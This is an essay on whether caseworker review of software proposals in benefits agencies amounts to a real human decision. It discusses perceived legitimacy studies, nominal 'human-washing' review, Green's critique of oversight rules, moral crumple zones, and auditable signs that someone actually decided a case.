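Until a panel has considered a type of case, the agency has to decide the first few without a rule. A caseworker is a better choice than a coin toss, even if neither outcome is better, because the caseworker can write down what made the case difficult, which consideration decided it and why. When the panel later meets to decide how the agency should treat such families, it can read those notes and disagree with them, whereas coin tosses would have left it with only a list of outcomes.

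## Real legitimacy and the appearance of it

A panel can learn from a caseworker's notes only if the caseworker really made the decision. The parent who receives a demand for 3,000 euros also wants to know whether a person really decided the case, but is much less likely than the panel to find out, because the letter carries a caseworker's name whether that person spent 45 minutes or 54 seconds on the file.

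A decision can seem more or less legitimate than it is. One parent may trust a demand because it carries a signature, even though nobody considered it. Another may resent a demand as cold and mechanical even though parliament authorised the software, a public panel wrote the rule, and an official would have listened to any objection.

Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy, which matters for practical reasons. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, start from research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, add that a democratic government has to respond in some way to its citizens' preferences about procedures. But people can be content with a procedure because they are mistaken about how it works.

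### Three premises

The argument for sending the parent's file to a caseworker goes like this:

1. Someone who has the authority to decide, and who must answer for the result, should decide an open case.
2. Escalation gives the case to such a person.
3. That person decides it.

If all this is true, the parent has a reason to accept the outcome, even though another caseworker might have chosen differently. They could not have had this reason if unauthorised software had decided the case.

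An agency can check from its paperwork whether an escalated case reaches a caseworker with the authority to decide it. A contractor who may correct the arithmetic but not grant a waiver lacks that authority. It is harder to check whether the caseworker actually decides the case, because that depends on what they do between opening the file and clicking a button.

When an agency escalates more cases than its caseworkers have time to decide, they are less likely to make the decisions themselves. Each file still goes to an authorised official, and the letter still has that official's name on it and explains how to appeal. The parent would see no difference, and a court reading the file might not either. But the software's proposal settles many of the cases, so whoever set its weights has decided them without the authority to do so.

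Kaczmarczyk (2026), in *Iluzja kontroli* ("The illusion of control"), reaches a similar conclusion about EU law. A formal review is not enough if the reviewer lacks the tools, knowledge or time to assess the case. In that case, the reviewer's presence may only legitimise the system and hide the lack of human control.

This failure is unusually hard to notice in open cases. If reviewers approve wrong calculations, somebody may eventually find the mistakes, but if they approve recovery wherever the law also allowed a waiver, every demand is lawful and auditors looking for errors will find none.

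The parent may also lose legal protection. Under Austria's new law, people can cancel an openly automated decision by objecting to it. They have no such right against a decision that counts as human, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not help unless someone shows that the human involvement was nominal.

When a caseworker signs a software proposal without reading it, nobody has weighed a family's livelihood against public money. This differs from the long-standing practice of officials signing other people's work. English law, for example, has long treated a decision that a civil servant takes on a minister's behalf as the minister's own, but the civil servant has considered the case and the minister answers to parliament for it. The agency could openly adopt the software's weighting of these interests as its policy, but the caseworker's signature would then add very little.

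### How people rate human and automated decisions

In the first robot-court experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a 2,500-dollar camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. He lost in every version. Chen and colleagues randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision-maker reached the result. People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58.

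A hearing and a traceable decision each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. This was also true for the algorithm, although its "hearing" consisted of John talking to a computer that transcribed what he said. In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human who offered neither.

The three stories differ in how much value judgment they require. Whether a camera lens has a smudge on it is a question of fact, while a sentence for manslaughter requires weighing blame, character and personal stress. If people thought that value judgments in particular belonged to humans, the gap should have been much larger for sentencing. It was about 0.56 points for sentencing and 0.35 for the camera, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that the public wants a person specifically for questions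 the law leaves open.

Chen and colleagues also looked at why people preferred the human in the bail story. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 per cent of the gap, and beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts for 27 per cent. Whether John felt he had a voice accounted for only 2 per cent. These percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they suggest that people trust human judges partly because they expect them to be thorough. If so, a caseworker who signs without reading benefits from trust that other caseworkers have earned.

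People also tend to prefer a human decision-maker outside the courtroom. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States each about one of four decisions: health insurance premiums, hiring, prison sentences or mortgage rates. Participants rated how acceptable it would be for a human or an automated system to make the decision, and explained why. They significantly preferred the human in three of the four settings. Many valued a person's ability to understand context and consider things that data leave out, although they worried about bias in both people and machines. The overpaid parent would probably want a human reviewer for the same reasons, which call for someone who reads the file.

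Appeals can also affect whether automated decisions seem legitimate. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) studied this perception for public decisions, using short invented cases that varied the type of decision, the safeguards around it, the data it used and the errors it produced. Their companion study of company decisions, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), found that common safeguards such as notices and impact statements did not generally make decisions seem more legitimate. Good outcomes did, and stronger safeguards such as an appeal process could help. It makes sense that people respond more to something they can use than to a document about the system. But most people will not use the appeal process, so they cannot know whether anyone would read their appeal carefully.

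### Do people notice a nominal review?

To find out whether people distinguish real review from nominal review, researchers have to vary how thorough the review is, not just compare humans with machines. At least two projects have done this.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans online and gave each of them one of four procedures, applied to police deployment, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants did not learn the outcome of any case. They rated the procedures' fairness from 1 to 7:

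| Procedure | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A person always does their own analysis, with the algorithm's assessment as well | 5.20 |
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| A person has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

Participants rated thorough review 0.36 points higher than occasional review. But they rated the version in which the official usually relied on the algorithm about the same as one in which a person did all the work, and the small difference between those two could be chance. Even the fully automated procedure scored above the middle of the scale.

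People preferred thorough review partly because they expected it to be more accurate. That reason makes sense when an official is predicting whether a pupil will graduate, but not in an open case, which has no correct answer to predict. A parent in an open case needs thorough review so that the choice is made by someone who has considered what both options would mean.

The more recent project, by an overlapping team, studied judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants rated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. The Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) describes an earlier stage of the project, in which the researchers also randomly varied whether the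 human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

Adding a human reviewer, even for a minimal review, closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", using nominal oversight to make an organisation's flawed automated process look legitimate. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions, and rated decisions made by an AI alone as less fair.

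The two projects reached different conclusions about whether more thorough review makes a procedure seem fairer, perhaps because one described officials and the other described judges. Both found that a procedure with very little human review can seem as fair as one carried out entirely by people, which matters more for an overworked agency.

Participants may have had good reasons for this. They might have thought that even a quick look catches the worst mistakes, or that it is better to have a named person who can be embarrassed in public. They were also judging imaginary cases, and a parent with 3,000 euros at stake might be less forgiving.

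Real recipients have even less information than the participants in these experiments, who were told how much review took place. A benefits letter normally doesn't say. A better test would show people real letters, some from caseworkers who had 45 minutes per file and some from caseworkers who had one minute, and ask them to guess which were which. Until somebody runs that test, an agency cannot treat public satisfaction as evidence that its caseworkers are deciding cases.

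### Green's case against oversight rules

If minimal review reassures the public, it may also reassure legislators. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can check the software, when most of the evidence suggests they can't do so reliably. The rules then make matters worse by leading governments to adopt software they would otherwise have rejected or had to improve.

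Green's main example is a 2016 judgment of Wisconsin's Supreme Court, *State v. Loomis*. Judges in the state could see a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing people. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but allowed their use provided that judges received a list of warnings and kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to show judges the score if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it does change sentences, the court's worries remain, and a judge's discretion does not make the score more accurate.

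Governments can also change their description of a system to suit the audience. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers. When critics objected, the service called the same algorithm a mere "second opinion" for its staff to review.

Much of Green's evidence is about predictions, which can turn out wrong in a way that a lawful choice between recovery and a waiver cannot. So the finding that people are bad at catching errors is not, by itself, a reason to keep caseworkers from handling open cases. The point about false reassurance applies more strongly, because once a caseworker signs every demand, few people will ask who decided that public money should count for slightly more than a family's livelihood.

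Green doesn't think better checking would fully solve the problem, because reviewers who caught every error would still lend respectability to a system that should not exist, such as one that expands surveillance. This objection seems right about some police technology, but it is weaker for a benefits agency, which has a lawful reason to recover overpayments and needs some way to decide when to do so.

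Green's alternative requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. The more discretion the decision requires, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If people and software are to work together, the agency must show by experiment that they do so well, preferably testing first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. It must also plan to keep monitoring them afterwards.

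The public or an elected body then has to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies do with new regulations.

Under this scheme, people would decide the parent's case, and software would assist them only if rigorous research showed that it helped. An agency with too few caseworkers would have to admit the shortage before the first letter went out. A council can also rubber-stamp a 200-page report without reading it, but it would have one report to read instead of 100,000 files, and opponents could attend the meeting.

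### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, the person nearest to it often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, a human operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

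One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and much of the discussion afterwards focused on those more than on the automation that had left them with so little practice.

Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief did too, attributing the arrest to sloppy investigative work and saying that the detective and a commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the operators should have investigated more carefully,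 but the chief's department chose to give them that software.

A caseworker who signs hundreds of demands a day could end up in the same position. If a newspaper reports that a family lost its home over the agency's own mistake, the agency can name the official who approved recovery. In an open case, that official made no legal error and would be taking the blame for a harsh choice built into the software's settings.

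Giving reviewers too little time also weakens the argument for escalation. The person who decides an open case is supposed to answer for it, which means being able to explain the choice and to choose differently next time. A caseworker who has only one minute per case can be punished for a decision but cannot explain much about it, and will be just as rushed when deciding the next one.

### Whether better design can repair review

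Other scholars think Green gives up on reviewers too early. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes designing institutions on that assumption. Overseers would have to justify their actions, hold limited mandates, make some decisions collectively and face review by courts. Democracies already treat ministers and judges this way, rather than doing without them because of their failings.

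Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an individual overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An agency can influence all four. For example, the parent's caseworker must be able to stop the demand, see the rent and the debts, be alert enough to think about them, and care more about deciding properly than about meeting a recovery target.

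Green agrees that design can improve review but considers it an open question by how much. One reason for Green's doubt is that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is strong where there is a right answer but weaker for open cases, because a caseworker who weighs a family's livelihood against public money isn't trying to predict better than the software. Good design may therefore achieve more in these cases than the experiments on accuracy suggest.

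Better design doesn't give reviewers more time, though, and some tasks are too large for one person. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that judges alone cannot oversee high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act, and proposes a different way of involving them. If judges, with their training and independence, cannot do this alone, a benefits office should not expect each caseworker to supervise the software while also deciding the parent's case.

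A more modest defence of imperfect review is that it gives people something to contest. A parent who receives a decision from a named official can ask what that official considered, and complain if the answer leaves out the rent. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam won partly because the company could not back up its claim of human review, so even a false claim can help people who are able to test it in court.

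Most people cannot contest a decision, and a review on request may come too late. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve qualified staff when users complain about moderation decisions, but Schwemer and Koivisto, writing on Verfassungsblog, doubt that a review at that stage can always undo the damage. The public's trust in brief review may make this worse. A parent who believes a caseworker has already weighed everything has less reason to complain, so the nominal review may discourage the objections that would have shown how little was reviewed.

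### Signs that somebody decided

Since recipients can't see how a caseworker worked, auditors, courts and journalists need things they can check. Six are fairly easy to observe.

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| Time | How long reviewers spend on a file, according to the system's log |
| Information | Whether they open the documents and contact the family when something is unclear |
| Authority | Whether they grant waivers against the software's proposal without asking permission |
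| Specific reasons | Whether the reasons in a letter would fit a different family just as well |
| Independence | Whether their decisions on closed files follow random suggestions |
| Effect on later cases | Whether their decisions have ever changed a rule or the software |

Some of these are better at exposing a nominal review than at proving a real one. Nobody can decide an open case in 54 seconds, but a log that shows 45 minutes may only mean that the caseworker left the file open while doing something else. Authority on paper means little if reviewers remember a colleague being penalized for granting too many waivers. An auditor should therefore ask how many waivers reviewers have granted against a proposal, and how managers responded.

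Written reasons used to be among the best signs that someone had considered the case, because writing about a particular family took effort. "Recovery is not unreasonable in your circumstances" could go to anyone. A letter might instead say that the parent pays 900 euros a month in rent from an income of 1,700, that instalments of 60 euros would still leave enough for food, and that this was the deciding reason for recovery. In the past, only someone who had read the file could have written that, but a language model can now do it in seconds. An agency that uses such a model should have caseworkers note the deciding reason in their own words before they see a draft.

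The agency could also print some of this on the letter, for example "A caseworker spent 38 minutes on your file and spoke to you on 4 May." The parent could partly check this, since they would know whether anyone called. If the agency could not truthfully print such a sentence, it would at least have to consider what purpose the signature on the letter serves.

Changes to later cases are the slowest sign of real legitimacy to appear and probably the hardest to fake. Suppose caseworkers write in forty files that they chose a waiver because of the cost of caring for a disabled child. If the software still proposes recovery for the forty-first family, the first forty did get a human decision, but the next family depends on a caseworker having enough time to make the same decision again.
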